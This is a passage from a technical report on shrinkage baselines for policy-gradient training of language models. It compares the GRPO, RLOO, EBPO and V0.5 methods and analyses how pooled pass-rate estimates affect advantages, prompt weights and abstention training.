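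In the optimizer, two baselines can give the same expected update and still lead to different results. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) tested this on a toy problem with three actions and fixed rewards. It compared one baseline above the minimum-variance value with another equally far below it, so the gradients had equal variance. All 15 runs with the high baseline found the best action, but some runs with the low one settled on a worse action, because most advantages were positive and the learner kept reinforcing whatever it had just tried. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) cites suggestions that limiting this behavior may matter more than reducing variance. Both papers study natural policy gradient, which takes especially large steps for rare actions, so the size of the effect may not carry over to language models.

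Decugis and colleagues find a related effect with Adam, the optimizer they use for language models. Because Adam rescales each parameter's step, even a small imbalance between positive and negative advantages can noticeably change the probabilities of tokens the model never sampled. They warn that overestimating the pass rate would make the net advantage negative and the model's outputs more random, while underestimating it would push the model toward a narrow set of responses. Shrinkage overestimates the pass rates of hard prompts and underestimates those of easy ones. With a common λ and the batch mean as the target, the resulting imbalances sum to zero over the batch but not within each prompt.

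### A divisor sets the weight of each prompt

Davis and Recht show that dividing by the group's standard deviation changes the objective. In large groups, GRPO maximizes the average of 2 arcsin √p instead of the average of p, where p is a prompt's pass rate. GRPO therefore weights each prompt by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 3.3 at p = 0.1 and 2 at p = 0.5.

Pooling the divisor brings these weights closer together. If the batch's typical standard deviation is 0.4, moving each prompt's value halfway toward it gives weights of 2.9 and 2.2. The hard prompt's extra weight falls from 67% to 29%. With full pooling, all prompts have the same divisor, and training maximizes the average pass rate again. A trainer who wants that objective can leave out the per-prompt divisor.

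Small groups add noise to the weights. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that a correct rollout's advantage is the square root of the ratio of wrong to correct rollouts. If one answer out of eight is correct, its advantage is √7, or about 2.65, compared with 0.875 before dividing by the group's standard deviation. On a prompt that the model should decline, that answer may be a lucky guess.

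### Estimates inside the reward or the advantage

A baseline cancels because it is the same for every response the model could give, but a term that applies only to some responses does not.

To see the difference, return to the prompt with a pass rate of 0.2. Suppose the trainer now uses the estimated abstention value directly as the advantage of abstaining, and scores attempts only against one another. The attempts have an average advantage of zero, so they no longer push the abstention logit either way. With the true value of 0.6, the expected push is 0.25 × 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.1125, as before. But if attempts across the batch have a pass rate of 0.65, shrinkage gives:

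| λ | Estimated pass rate | Estimated abstention value | Expected push on abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | +0.60 | +0.1125 |
| 0.4 | 0.38 | +0.24 | +0.0450 |
| 0.7 | 0.515 | −0.03 | −0.0056 |

At λ = 0.7, training now teaches the model to answer. More rollouts will not correct this if λ stays the same, because the bias has become part of the objective.

A milder case is a weight on the advantage. Yang and colleagues multiply each advantage by a factor that depends on how far the prompt's success rate is from a running estimate of the model's overall success rate. This estimate therefore controls how much training favors hard prompts. In Decugis and colleagues' formula for the method, with its scale set to 1, prompts with success rates of 0.1 and 0.9 both get a weight of 1.41 when the overall rate is 0.5. When the overall rate is 0.8, their weights are 1.86 and 1.09.

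Other rewards use accuracy to decide how much to penalize long reasoning. In *Think in Blocks* (2025), the length penalty matters more as accuracy rises. If a trainer used a pooled per-prompt estimate to set this penalty, a hard prompt in an easy batch would get too large a penalty, and the model would lose reasoning it needs to solve that prompt.

Sometimes the estimate is meant to change the training objective. In *SanSi* (2026), a model assigns a probability to each possible answer. The reward for a sampled answer is 1 if it is correct or 0 if it is not, minus the probability the model gave it. Because the amount subtracted differs between answers, it does not cancel out on average. The expected update reduces half the Brier score (the sum of squared gaps between the probabilities and the correct outcome), scaled by (G − 1)/G. Replacing the model's own probability with a pooled estimate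 would lose this guarantee. Across three random seeds, calibration error was 0.093, 0.071 and 0.064, compared with 0.099, 0.100 and 0.079 for ordinary supervised training.

### Choosing prompts and writing labels

Many selection rules favor prompts with pass rates near 0.5. One reason, given in *Learning on the Job* (2025), is that the average absolute advantage under GRPO is greatest there when groups are large. Pooling can change which prompts look closest to 0.5. For example, moving estimates of 0.2 and 0.7 halfway toward a batch mean of 0.8 changes them to 0.5 and 0.75, so a rule that targets 0.5 would now choose the harder prompt instead of the easier one.

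If the rule for selecting prompts uses earlier rollouts, the update for each selected prompt is still correct on average, but the mix of prompts changes. For abstention, the selection rule may be a bigger problem than the shrinkage. A prompt with a pass rate near zero teaches little about answering correctly, but it is useful for learning to abstain as long as the model sometimes abstains and sometimes guesses. Selecting only prompts with pass rates near 0.5 removes these prompts.

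When the estimate is used to choose a training label, no later reward can correct a mistake. At a threshold of 0.5, the example prompt should have the label "I don't know", but the pooled estimate of 0.515 gives it an answer as its label instead. Supervised training would then make the model more likely to answer each time it sees the prompt.

A trainer can avoid many such errors by labeling only clear cases. With a uniform prior, two correct answers out of eight leave a 9% probability that the true pass rate is above 0.5, which may be low enough for an "I don't know" label. Four out of eight leave a 50% probability, so the trainer should sample more rollouts or leave the prompt unlabeled. These probabilities also depend on the prior, so a strong pooled prior can make a wrong label look certain.

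### The five uses compared

| Use | Does bias in the estimate matter? | Safe default |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Not on average, if the baseline is independent of the response; clipping, old rollouts and the optimizer can make it matter | Leave out the rollout's own reward, compute λ from other prompts, keep saturated groups and make few updates per batch |
| Divisor | Yes: it changes the weight of each prompt | Use no per-prompt divisor, or one divisor for the whole batch |
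| Term in the reward or advantage | Yes: it changes the objective and can reverse the push on abstention | Score the actual outcomes with fixed rewards; if an estimate is necessary, use little pooling and extra rollouts near the threshold |
| Rule for choosing prompts | Yes: it changes the mix of prompts | Choose from earlier rollouts and reserve part of each batch for random prompts, including very hard ones |
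| Training label | Yes: a wrong label teaches the wrong decision | Label only clear cases; sample more rollouts for the rest or leave them unlabeled |

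## Choosing how strongly to shrink

The published experiments on shrinkage in language-model training pool information in the baseline, the use that tolerates errors better than the other four. The trainer still has to choose the shrinkage coefficient λ. Two of the methods below estimate it from the rewards, and two fix it in advance.

### The shrinkage baseline

Zeng and colleagues, who presented their method at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, leave data out at two levels. Their baseline for one rollout is

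b = (1 − λ) × (mean of the prompt's other rollouts) + λ × (mean of the other prompts)

The rollout's own reward enters neither mean. They choose λ to minimize the expected squared gap between the baseline and the true pass rate. Apart from a small term for noise in the batch mean, this error is

(1 − λ)² v + λ² s

Here s is again the between-prompt variance, and v is the mean reward variance divided by G − 1, because each prompt-level mean uses G − 1 rollouts. With n prompts in the batch, the best coefficient is

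λ* = (n − 1)/n × v/(v + s)

With 64 prompts, the factor (n − 1)/n is 0.98, so the best coefficient λ* is close to the familiar ratio v/(v + s). At λ* the error is (1 − λ*)v, so pooling removes a share λ* of RLOO's baseline error.

A trainer doesn't know v or s, so the algorithm estimates both from the batch. For each prompt:

1. Take the sample variance of the rewards within each of the other prompts' groups, divide by G, and average the results to estimate v.
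2. Take the variance of the other prompts' mean rewards to estimate s.
3. Put both numbers into the formula for λ*.
4. Use the resulting λ in the baseline of every rollout for this prompt.

There is nothing to tune, and the code is about twenty lines long. Suppose one of a prompt's four rollouts is correct, the other prompts average 0.65, and λ is 0.22. The correct rollout has a baseline of 0.14 and an advantage of +0.86, compared with +1 under RLOO. Each wrong rollout has a baseline of 0.40 and an advantage of −0.40, compared with −0.33 under RLOO.

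### What the experiments found

Zeng and colleagues measured the baseline error directly, using checkpoints saved while training Qwen3-4B-Base on about 18,000 maths problems. They estimated each problem's true pass rate from 128 responses, then drew new, small groups of responses and compared each baseline with the estimated pass rate. Over 20 batches of 64 problems, the shrinkage baseline's squared error was 39.4% below RLOO's with two rollouts per prompt, 25.1% below with four and 13.4% below with eight. Its error was also lower than that of the batch mean and ReMax, which uses the reward of the model's single most likely response as the baseline.

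Shrinkage improved the gradient less than it improved the baseline. Gradient error was measured as the squared distance between small-sample gradients and a reference gradient computed from 256 responses to each of 128 problems. Shrinkage cut this error by 12.5%, 8.6% and 5.7% at two, four and eight rollouts. A smaller gain is expected because no baseline removes the variance of the reward itself. If gradient size were unrelated to reward, baseline error would make up only 1/G of the noise under RLOO with G rollouts, and the predicted cuts would be 19.7%, 6.3% and 1.7%. The measured cuts shrink more slowly as rollouts increase, so gradient size is probably related to reward.

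That ceiling of 1/G also casts doubt on the variance reductions measured during training. In four comparisons, runs with the shrinkage baseline had gradient variance 11.2%, 17.4%, 31.6% and 67.1% below RLOO's. Under the same simplification, a perfect baseline could remove only half the variance even with two rollouts. Each method was training its own model, so the gradients came from policies that had drifted apart, and part of the larger reductions probably comes from differences between the models.

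The best evidence on final accuracy comes from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, because it repeats every run with five random seeds. The model was Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, trained for 500 steps with 64 problems per step. Average test accuracy, in percent, was:

| Baseline | 2 rollouts | 4 rollouts | 8 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinkage | 55.2 | 57.3 | 58.9 |
| RLOO | 54.5 | 56.3 | 58.3 |
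| GRPO | 53.7 | 56.2 | 58.3 |
| Mean of the other prompts | 54.2 | 56.1 | 57.2 |
| REINFORCE++ | 54.8 | 55.3 | 57.3 |
| ReMax | 54.7 | 56.5 | 57.8 |

Shrinkage beats RLOO by 0.7, 1.0 and 0.6 points. Calculated from the individual runs, these gaps are 2.1, 2.3 and 1.4 standard errors, so none is convincing alone. Together they come to about 3.3 standard errors, good evidence of a real but small gain. Final accuracy doesn't depend strongly on λ here, since even the extremes, RLOO (λ = 0) and the mean of the other prompts (λ = 1), differ by only 0.3 points at two and four rollouts.

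Gains elsewhere were often larger. Relative gains on competition maths were 2.3% to 5.5%. On Knights and Knaves, a set of puzzles about who is lying, accuracy on four-person problems rose from 58.4% to 75.9%. The baseline also helped when rewards came from a learned model of human preferences. On one benchmark of difficult user requests, the win rate rose from 5.6% to 7.4%. Zeng and colleagues don't report repeated training runs for these results, so the variation between seeds is unknown.

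Two further tests varied the mix of prompts. For mixed difficulty, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on pairs of puzzle sizes:

| People per puzzle | RLOO accuracy | Shrinkage accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | 20.3% | 25.7% |
| 3 and 7 | 17.7% | 23.9% |
| 2 and 9 | 31.1% | 34.3% |

The estimated λ fell as the sizes moved apart, as it should when s grows, and the gain was smallest for the widest mix. These are averages over both sizes, so they don't show whether the nine-person puzzles gained anything.

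To test mixed tasks, the team combined four-person puzzles with Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 13% of one and 15% of the other, so combining them changed the subject matter but hardly affected the spread of difficulty. With λ set to 0.4 and four rollouts, gradient variance fell by 14.7% on the puzzles, 11.8% on Countdown and 5.3% on the mixture. A value near 0.4 was best in all three cases. The reduction may be smaller on the mixture because the gradients from different tasks point in different directions, which adds variance that no baseline can remove.

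### EBPO

Han and colleagues, at Meta, take their statistics from the whole training run. Their method, Empirical Bayes Policy Optimization (EBPO), keeps a running mean and variance of all rewards, and a running variance of the group means. It updates them with Welford's algorithm, which adds one value at a time without storing the old ones. The coefficient is

λ = (σ²/G) / (σ²/G + τ²)

where σ² is the variance of individual rewards and τ² is the variance of the group means. The baseline is (1 − λ) times the prompt's group mean plus λ times the running mean. EBPO then subtracts the batch's average advantage from every advantage and divides by the batch's standard deviation.

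The subtraction has a side effect that the paper doesn't discuss. Before it, the average advantage in the batch is λ × (batch mean − running mean). Subtracting this from each advantage leaves

r − (1 − λ) × group mean − λ × batch mean

The running mean cancels, so EBPO shrinks toward the current batch, much as Zeng and colleagues do. The training history affects only λ. This is fortunate because an average over the whole run would lag behind an improving model.

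On five maths benchmarks, Qwen3-8B had these average scores:

| Group size | EBPO | GRPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64.4 | 58.7 | +5.7 |
| 8 | 65.5 | 54.3 | +11.3 |
| 16 | 64.6 | 63.2 | +1.5 |
| 32 | 62.4 | 62.9 | −0.5 |

EBPO's lead over GRPO should shrink steadily as groups grow and disappear in large ones, because there is less sampling noise to remove. Instead, it doubles between four and eight rollouts, because GRPO scores 4.5 points lower with eight rollouts than with four. More rollouts per prompt should not make GRPO that much worse, so differences of several points can probably arise from chance or instability in a single run. If GRPO's score with eight rollouts had been between its scores with 4 and 16, EBPO's lead would have been 2 to 7 points.

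Han and colleagues evaluated each model 32 times, which averages out randomness in its answers to the test questions but not in its training. For every method, they trained for up to 1,000 steps and kept the checkpoint with the best validation score. Selecting checkpoints on validation data is normal practice, but it favors runs with a brief, lucky peak, and the table doesn't compare the methods at a fixed step.

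Nor does the comparison isolate shrinkage. The two methods also use different divisors, which changes the weight of each prompt. The scores in the table also come from training data grouped by topic; with shuffled data, EBPO averaged 60.0 at a group size of 4. Gains on other models were modest: 10.0 against 9.0 on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and 61.8 against 59.9 on Qwen3-14B. (The paper prints 61.35 for the Qwen3-14B average, but its five scores average 61.75.)

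### Does an all-failed group teach anything?

Han and colleagues present the non-zero signal in saturated groups as a main benefit of EBPO. When every rollout fails, EBPO gives each one a negative advantage instead of zero, and the penalty is larger when the model is doing well on other prompts.

Shrinkage can give a non-zero advantage to responses in a group with identical results, but whether this helps depends on the prompt. If the model can never solve the prompt, every response fails and the expected update is zero under any baseline that is independent of the responses. A non-zero advantage then only adds noise, by lowering the probability of whichever responses the model happened to sample. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *GAMESMITH* that, with their own shrinkage baseline, a non-zero advantage is necessary for a learning signal but not sufficient. In their training runs on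 two-player games, 4% to 13% of groups had identical results, yet no advantage was exactly zero.

If the prompt is hard but solvable, an all-failed group does carry information, because making wrong answers less likely makes right ones more likely. Suppose the pass rate is 0.1, with four rollouts, λ = 0.3 and a batch mean of 0.65. All four rollouts fail 66% of the time, and each then has an advantage of about −0.2. These groups supply 14% of the prompt's expected update with an independent baseline, and none under RLOO. The expected update is the same in both cases, so groups with both right and wrong answers supply correspondingly less of it with the independent baseline. For this prompt, shrinking toward the batch mean also raises the expected squared advantage by about 10%, because the batch mean is so far from 0.1.

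An impossible prompt is a different case when the model can abstain. If a wrong answer scores −1 and abstaining scores 0, a group of four wrong answers is evidence that the model should have abstained, and a negative advantage on all four pushes the model toward abstaining. The average push is the same as under RLOO, as in the earlier abstention example. This is a calculation rather than an experimental result, since EBPO's experiments used rewards of 0 and 1 with no reward for abstaining.

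EBPO's larger gradients during training don't settle the question, because noise also makes gradients larger. Final scores are ambiguous too. DAPO, which discards saturated groups, trailed EBPO by 12 points on Qwen3-8B but by less than half a point on Qwen3-14B. A better test would measure the distance to a reference gradient, as Zeng and colleagues did, using only prompts the model usually fails.

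### Both estimates count the noise twice

The two methods share a flaw in how they estimate s. The variance of the observed group means includes sampling noise:

s + (mean reward variance)/G

Both methods use this whole quantity in place of s. The formula for λ already adds the sampling variance in its denominator, so this substitution counts the noise twice there and makes λ too small. Zeng and colleagues also make a smaller error by dividing the reward variance by G, although the leave-one-out mean uses only G − 1 rollouts.

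The size of the error depends on how much the prompts differ. Suppose the mean reward variance is 0.1375 and each prompt has four rollouts. In a varied batch, pass rates average 0.65 with a standard deviation of 0.3, so s = 0.09. In a narrow batch, they average 0.82 with a standard deviation of 0.1, so s = 0.01. With many prompts, the coefficients are:

| | Varied batch | Narrow batch |
|---|---|---|
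| Best λ for the leave-one-out mean | 0.34 | 0.82 |
| Zeng and colleagues' estimate | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| Best λ for the full group mean | 0.28 | 0.77 |
| EBPO's published algorithm | 0.31 | 0.45 |

For example, the best coefficient for the varied batch is 0.0458/(0.0458 + 0.09) = 0.34, but the estimate is 0.0344/(0.0344 + 0.1244) = 0.22. The estimate levels off at about 0.5 even when all prompts are equally hard and full pooling is correct.

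EBPO comes close to the best value in the varied batch because a second error roughly cancels the first. The paper describes σ² as the variance within a prompt, but the published algorithm computes it from all rewards together, which adds the differences between prompts. In the narrow batch these differences are small, so the second error is too small to cancel the first and λ stays far too low.

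Han and colleagues deliberately leave sampling noise in their τ². They note that subtracting it can produce a negative variance, while leaving it in keeps λ between 0 and 1 and favors the prompt's own results. That is a reasonable argument for caution, but a trainer can also subtract the noise and replace any negative result with zero. With running statistics from thousands of prompts, negative results should be rare unless the prompts are alike.

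Zeng and colleagues' measurements of baseline error fit the double count well. If s is 0.9 times the mean reward variance, their estimate of λ should cut the error by 39%, 24% and 13% at two, four and eight rollouts, and they measured cuts of 39.4%, 25.1% and 13.4%. The best coefficient would have cut it by 53%, 27% and 14%, so on these problems the double count increases the error much only with two rollouts. This is a rough check, because the ratio of s to the mean reward variance must have changed as the model trained.

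In the test with mixed tasks, however, gradient variance was lowest near a coefficient of 0.4. The reported coefficients were 0.43 for the puzzles and 0.41 for Countdown. If they came from the usual estimate, removing the double count would raise both to about 0.8, far from that minimum. The formula minimizes the baseline's error, but gradient variance also depends on the size of each response's gradient, so the two can be lowest at different coefficients. Correcting the estimate therefore makes the baseline more accurate but may not make the gradient less noisy. Trying several values of λ on a saved checkpoint would show which gives the least noisy gradient.

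### How much a wrong coefficient costs

A moderate error in λ costs little. In a large batch, the extra squared error from using λ instead of the best value λ* is

(λ − λ*)² × (v + s)

Using half the best coefficient keeps three quarters of the possible improvement, while using twice the best coefficient loses all of it, and anything higher is worse than not pooling. Guessing too low is therefore safer than guessing too high, which is a point in favor of the two flawed estimates.

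Li and colleagues tested this formula while training models to play two-player games against themselves. A game returns +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Their baseline averages a game's K other results in the batch with a prediction from earlier batches. The prediction counts as κ imaginary results, so its weight is λ = κ/(K + κ). The main runs used κ = 4 and K = 4, which gave the prediction and the other results equal weight.

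To measure the error, they froze two checkpoints of Qwen3-4B-Base, played 535 games with one and 1,500 with the other, and recomputed every baseline on the same results:

| κ | λ | Squared error, step 40 | Squared error, step 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (own results only) | 0 | 0.233 | 0.240 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.154 | 0.161 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.118 | 0.124 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.093 | 0.096 |
| 8 | 0.67 | 0.090 | 0.087 |
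| 16 | 0.80 | 0.103 | 0.095 |
| Infinite (prediction only) | 1 | 0.148 | 0.129 |

Raising κ from 4 to 16 changes the error by at most 0.01, while dropping the prediction adds about 0.14. The formula's predictions were within about 0.01 of the measurements throughout. Li and colleagues subtract the sampling noise when they estimate the spread. Their estimate of the best κ stayed between 5 and 8 during training. In a run that used this estimate instead of κ = 4, benchmark scores at three checkpoints differed by −1.6, −1.7 and +0.1 points. With only one run of each, these differences are not evidence for either choice.

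On 13 reasoning benchmarks, the method beat one that keeps a separate running average for each game by 0.5 to 2.2 points across four models. Shrinkage may not explain the whole gain, because the method also subtracts an estimate of how good the current position is. In a variant that played each game only once per step, the baseline had no other results to use and relied entirely on the prediction. This variant scored within 0.3 points of the main runs, which again suggests that final performance is less sensitive to λ than the baseline's error is.

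### Fixing the strength in advance

A fixed pseudo-count κ adapts to the number of rollouts but not to the spread of difficulty. For the two batches above, with four rollouts and shrinkage toward the batch mean, each rule would cut RLOO's baseline error by:

| Rule | Varied batch | Narrow batch |
|---|---|---|
| Best λ | 34% | 82% |
| Zeng and colleagues' estimate | 29% | 64% |
| κ = 2 | 33% | 61% |
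| κ = 4 | 18% | 75% |

A pseudo-count of 2 does about as well as the estimate in both batches, but copying a value from another task is riskier. The best κ is the mean reward variance divided by s. The fit to Zeng and colleagues' measurements suggests that s is 0.9 times that variance for maths problems, which would make the best κ about 1. The value of 4 that worked well for games would then give λ = 0.57 instead of the best value of 0.27, and the baseline's error would be 6% higher than with no pooling.

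An even simpler rule fixes the target as well. *Train Less, Learn More* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) does this for saturated groups in a method called Adaptive Efficient Rollout Optimization (AERO), which replaces the group mean with (k + 1)/(G + 2), where k is the number of correct rollouts. This shrinks the mean toward 0.5 with a pseudo-count of 2, regardless of the rest of the batch. With eight rollouts, the baseline is 0.1 for an all-failed group and 0.9 for an all-correct group, so each response has an advantage of −0.1 or +0.1 before any scaling.

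Mixed groups keep their ordinary mean, so a rollout's own reward helps determine which formula applies to it. This slightly changes the objective. Without division by the standard deviation, a prompt with a pass rate of 0.1 gets about 5% more weight than one with a rate of 0.5.

Zhang and colleagues tested this prior without the rest of AERO by adding it alone to GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Average accuracy over eight attempts rose from 31.8% to 32.2%, and the share of problems solved at least once rose from 58.0% to 59.4%. The gain in average accuracy is probably within the noise, because a slightly larger gap of 0.5 points between the complete method and GRPO on the same model had a p-value of 0.28. Gradient norms were about 1.5 times as large with the prior, which could reflect signal, noise or both. AERO's large savings in compute come from how it allocates and discards rollouts, so they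 are little evidence about the prior.

A trainer who prefers a fixed pseudo-count, κ, can calculate it from a saved checkpoint by sampling a few hundred prompts and applying the method of moments to their success rates. This gives 1.5 for the varied batch and about 14 for the narrow one. The right value changes as the model learns, so it needs recalculating periodically, and rounding it down is safer than rounding it up.

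## Choosing what to shrink toward: topics, predictions and similar prompts

The best shrinkage coefficient λ depends on how far the true pass rates typically are from the pooling target. If the target is the batch mean, that distance reflects the whole range of difficulty in the batch. A separate target for each prompt can be closer to its true pass rate, which makes heavier pooling safe for most prompts. This target could be the average for the prompt's topic, another model's prediction, or a prediction from the model's own internal states.

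### How survey offices handle small towns

Statistical offices publish figures for towns where they have surveyed only a few people. The 1970 US census asked about income in only a fifth of households, so a village's average could rest on a few dozen people. The Census Bureau at first gave places with fewer than 500 residents their county's average, which is full pooling. Fay and Herriot (1979), in *Estimates of Income for Small Places*, instead combined each place's own figure with a prediction from a regression. Their model has two equations:

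yᵢ = θᵢ + eᵢ

θᵢ = xᵢβ + uᵢ

Here yᵢ is the direct estimate from area i's own sample, θᵢ is the true value, and eᵢ is the sampling error, with variance vᵢ. The prediction xᵢβ uses covariates, which are facts the office already has about every area. For income, these included the county average, house values and tax returns. The area effect uᵢ is the area's real departure from its prediction, and its variance is s. The estimate is

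(1 − λᵢ)yᵢ + λᵢxᵢβ, with λᵢ = vᵢ/(vᵢ + s)

An area with a large sample has a small vᵢ, so its estimate puts most of the weight on its own figure. The ratio is the usual one, except that s now measures only the variation the covariates don't explain. The office estimates β and s from all the areas together.

Each part has a counterpart in training:

| Survey | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Direct estimate | Success rate in the prompt's own group |
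| Covariates | Topic, a smaller model's pass rate, internal states |
| Area effect | Gap between the prompt's pass rate and its prediction |
| Sampling variance | Noise from having few rollouts |

To see what a predictor is worth, take the varied batch from the previous section. Its pass rates average 0.65 with a variance of 0.09, and four rollouts give a sampling variance of 0.034. A predictor that explains half of the variation lowers s to 0.045. The best λ and the share of error that pooling removes are the same number, so both rise together:

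| Variation explained | Remaining s | Best λ | Average estimate for a prompt with pass rate 0.1 and prediction 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (target is the batch mean) | 0.090 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Half | 0.045 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Four fifths | 0.018 | 0.66 | 0.56 |

Prompts can keep different estimates under heavier pooling if each is shrunk toward its own prediction. Suppose two prompts each have two correct rollouts out of four, but their predicted success rates are 0.2 and 0.8. Shrinking both toward the batch mean gives 0.54 for each. Shrinking them toward predictions that explain half of the variation gives 0.37 and 0.63, even though the pooling is heavier (λ is larger).

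The last column shows that the more accurate a predictor is on average, the more weight it gets and the more it distorts the estimates for the few prompts it gets badly wrong. With the best predictor in the table, a prompt that the model solves one time in ten looks worth answering at a threshold of 0.5. Fay and Herriot protected unusual places by keeping the final estimate within one standard error of the direct one. In this batch that limit would be about 0.19, so the estimate for a prompt the model failed all four times could not exceed it.

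A regression also puts predictions on the right scale. If a smaller model's pass rate of 0.3 usually corresponds to 0.6 for the model in training, the fitted β corrects for the difference, while using the smaller model's rate directly would set the target too low.

### Topics and difficulty levels

A topic label is the simplest covariate. Han and colleagues prove that when topics differ in average difficulty, a topic's mean predicts its prompts' pass rates with less squared error than the overall mean does. The overall mean's error is the variance within topics plus the variance between topic means, and using topic means removes the second term. The gain can be small. If topics explained 20% of the variation in the varied batch, the best λ would rise only from 0.28 to 0.32.

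EBPO keeps one running mean across all topics. GPT-4.1 labels each problem with one topic, and the trainer sorts the data so that training covers one topic at a time. The proof assumes that the running mean has adapted to the current topic, but the published algorithm gives equal weight to every reward since training began. With ten topics of equal length, rewards from the tenth make up at most a tenth of the weight in the mean.

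Sorting by topic still changes the target, because EBPO in effect shrinks toward the current batch mean, which is then the topic's mean. The coefficient λ, however, depends on the variance between groups over the whole run. That variance includes differences between topics, so λ tends to be too small for a batch drawn from one topic.

The evidence on sorting is weak. EBPO's 4.4-point advantage on sorted over shuffled data could be due to chance, and sorting also changes the order in which the model learns. Han and colleagues also sorted problems from easy to hard by the base model's pass rate, and on this data EBPO beat GRPO by 4.0 points on AIME 2024 and 6.0 on AIME 2025. Each contest has 30 problems, so 6 points is less than two problems. Both methods trained on the same sorted data, so the comparison doesn't show what the sorting contributed.

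A trainer can compute topic means within a mixed batch, so it doesn't need to sort prompts into batches by topic. With 128 prompts spread over ten topics, each mean is based on about 13 prompts and has a standard error of about 0.09 in the varied batch. Rare topics have noisier means, which the trainer should in turn shrink toward the batch mean.

In DIAG, introduced earlier, Chen and colleagues score each topic by its share of useful problems (those with both right and wrong answers), shrunk toward the global share. With a prior strength of 10 and a global share of 0.6, a topic with no useful problems in three attempts scores 0.46, while one with none in thirty scores 0.15. DIAG also spends part of the practice budget on topics and difficulty levels chosen at random. It increases this part when useful problems become scarce, which gives neglected topics a chance to recover.

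Replacing the shrunken scores with raw rates lowered average accuracy on eight benchmarks from 52.8% to 51.8%. Nearly half of that difference came from AMC 2023, a set of 40 problems, and Chen and colleagues don't report repeated training runs. The student trains on pairs of right and wrong answers with direct preference optimization (DPO), so the result provides little evidence about pooled baselines.

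DIAG's score is also the wrong target for abstention. Suppose the student's success rate is 10% on every problem in one topic and 90% on every problem in another. With eight rollouts per problem, both topics give a mix of right and wrong answers 57% of the time. They therefore get the same score, although the student should decline the first topic and answer the second.

Topic labels are easy to obtain, but they give every prompt in a topic the same target. Suppose the model fails all four attempts at a prompt in a topic with an average pass rate of 0.8. With λ = 0.32, the prompt's estimated pass rate is 0.26, compared with 0.18 when shrinking toward the batch mean. Shrinking toward the topic mean improves the estimates for most prompts in the topic but makes this one worse.

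### A frozen value model

A value model predicts the reward that a language model will earn on a prompt. It is usually trained alongside the language model so that its predictions keep up with the language model's changes. *V0.5* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a frozen value model instead. Its input includes 256 recent prompts with the current language model's results, and from these it predicts the chance of success on a new prompt. These results change as the language model improves, so the predictions can change too without retraining the value model.

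V0.5 scores a correct answer +1 and a wrong one −1. A predicted pass rate of 0.6 therefore becomes an expected reward of +0.2. Let d be the gap between the group's mean reward and this prediction. With G rollouts, the method allows for the largest possible sampling variance, 1/G, and attributes any excess in d² to an error in the prediction. In this report's convention, the weight on the prediction is

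λ = 1 if d² ≤ 1/G, and λ = 1/(G × d²) otherwise

The baseline equals the prediction as long as the data could plausibly agree with it, and moves toward the data as the conflict grows. With four rollouts and a prediction of +0.2:

| Correct rollouts | Group mean | λ | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.0 | 0.17 | −0.79 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.51 | −0.14 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 1 | +0.20 |
| 3 | +0.5 | 1 | +0.20 |
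| 4 | +1.0 | 0.39 | +0.69 |

With two successes, the baseline stays at the prediction, because a gap of 0.2 is well within the noise. With four failures, the gap is 1.2, and the group's own results get 83% of the weight.

This resembles the capped James–Stein formula applied to one prompt. Stein's theorem needs at least three quantities, so its guarantee doesn't apply, and the method does worse than the group mean on some prompts. Averaging over all possible groups of four gives these squared errors, still with a prediction of +0.2:

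| True pass rate | Group mean | V0.5 | Fixed λ of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (prediction correct) | 0.240 | 0.074 | 0.060 |
| 0.3 | 0.210 | 0.196 | 0.143 |
| 0.1 | 0.090 | 0.178 | 0.273 |

V0.5 cuts the error by 69% when the prediction is right, but doubles it when the true pass rate is instead 0.1, mainly because a single success raises the baseline to −0.14. A fixed weight of one half would triple the error, so the conflict test limits the added error from a bad prediction but doesn't remove it.

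V0.5 can also respond to a conflict by buying more rollouts. Let D be the excess, d² − 1/G. The target number of rollouts is

1/√c − 1/D

where c is the cost assigned to one rollout. Zhang and colleagues set c = 0.0039, which caps the total at 16. After four failures in the example, D is 1.19 and the target is about 15. After one success in four, it is about 12. The trainer adds two rollouts at a time and recalculates. If the conflict persists, the prediction's weight keeps falling.

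Even if the prediction of 0.6 is right, the test will flag 31% of groups for more rollouts because they have zero, one or four successes. If a prediction of 0.9 is right, the test will flag only 5%. To keep its hardware busy, the system stops adding rollouts once fewer than a quarter of the prompts in the batch need them. In a mostly easy batch, a single badly predicted prompt may therefore get no extra rollouts.

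The baseline and λ both depend on the rollout's own reward, which, as explained earlier, can change the weight of each prompt in the objective. For example, if two prompts have pass rates of 0.6 and 0.1 and the prediction is 0.6 for both, then with four rollouts and V0.5's divisor, the first prompt gets about 17% more weight than the second.

In training on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, V0.5 learned faster than GRPO and DAPO on six maths benchmarks and finished more than 10% ahead on some. Even without extra rollouts, V0.5 with groups of four or eight rollouts per prompt beat GRPO with groups of 16. The baseline doesn't account for all of this gain, because the total number of rollouts per step was the same, so smaller groups covered more prompts, and GRPO, unlike V0.5, had a small penalty for moving away from the starting model. With only one or two rollouts per prompt, a single unlucky result is enough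 to reject a good prediction, and training failed to converge.

The value model took about 40 hours to train on 128 GPUs, using results from training runs of many different models, each with more than 200 checkpoints. That much compute only makes sense if many training runs use the value model. It can separate prompts by content, which a topic mean cannot, but its predictions may fail on prompts unlike those in its training data.

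A Fay–Herriot fit would estimate the value model's error over the whole batch instead of one prompt at a time. On the 0-to-1 scale, if the average squared gap between group means and predictions is 0.08 and sampling noise accounts for 0.034, then s is 0.046 and λ is 0.43 for every prompt. This is steadier than a test on four rollouts, but it gives a badly wrong prediction the same weight as a good one. Fay and Herriot's one-standard-error limit would help when a prediction is badly wrong.

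### Cached rollouts, rescaled by the batch

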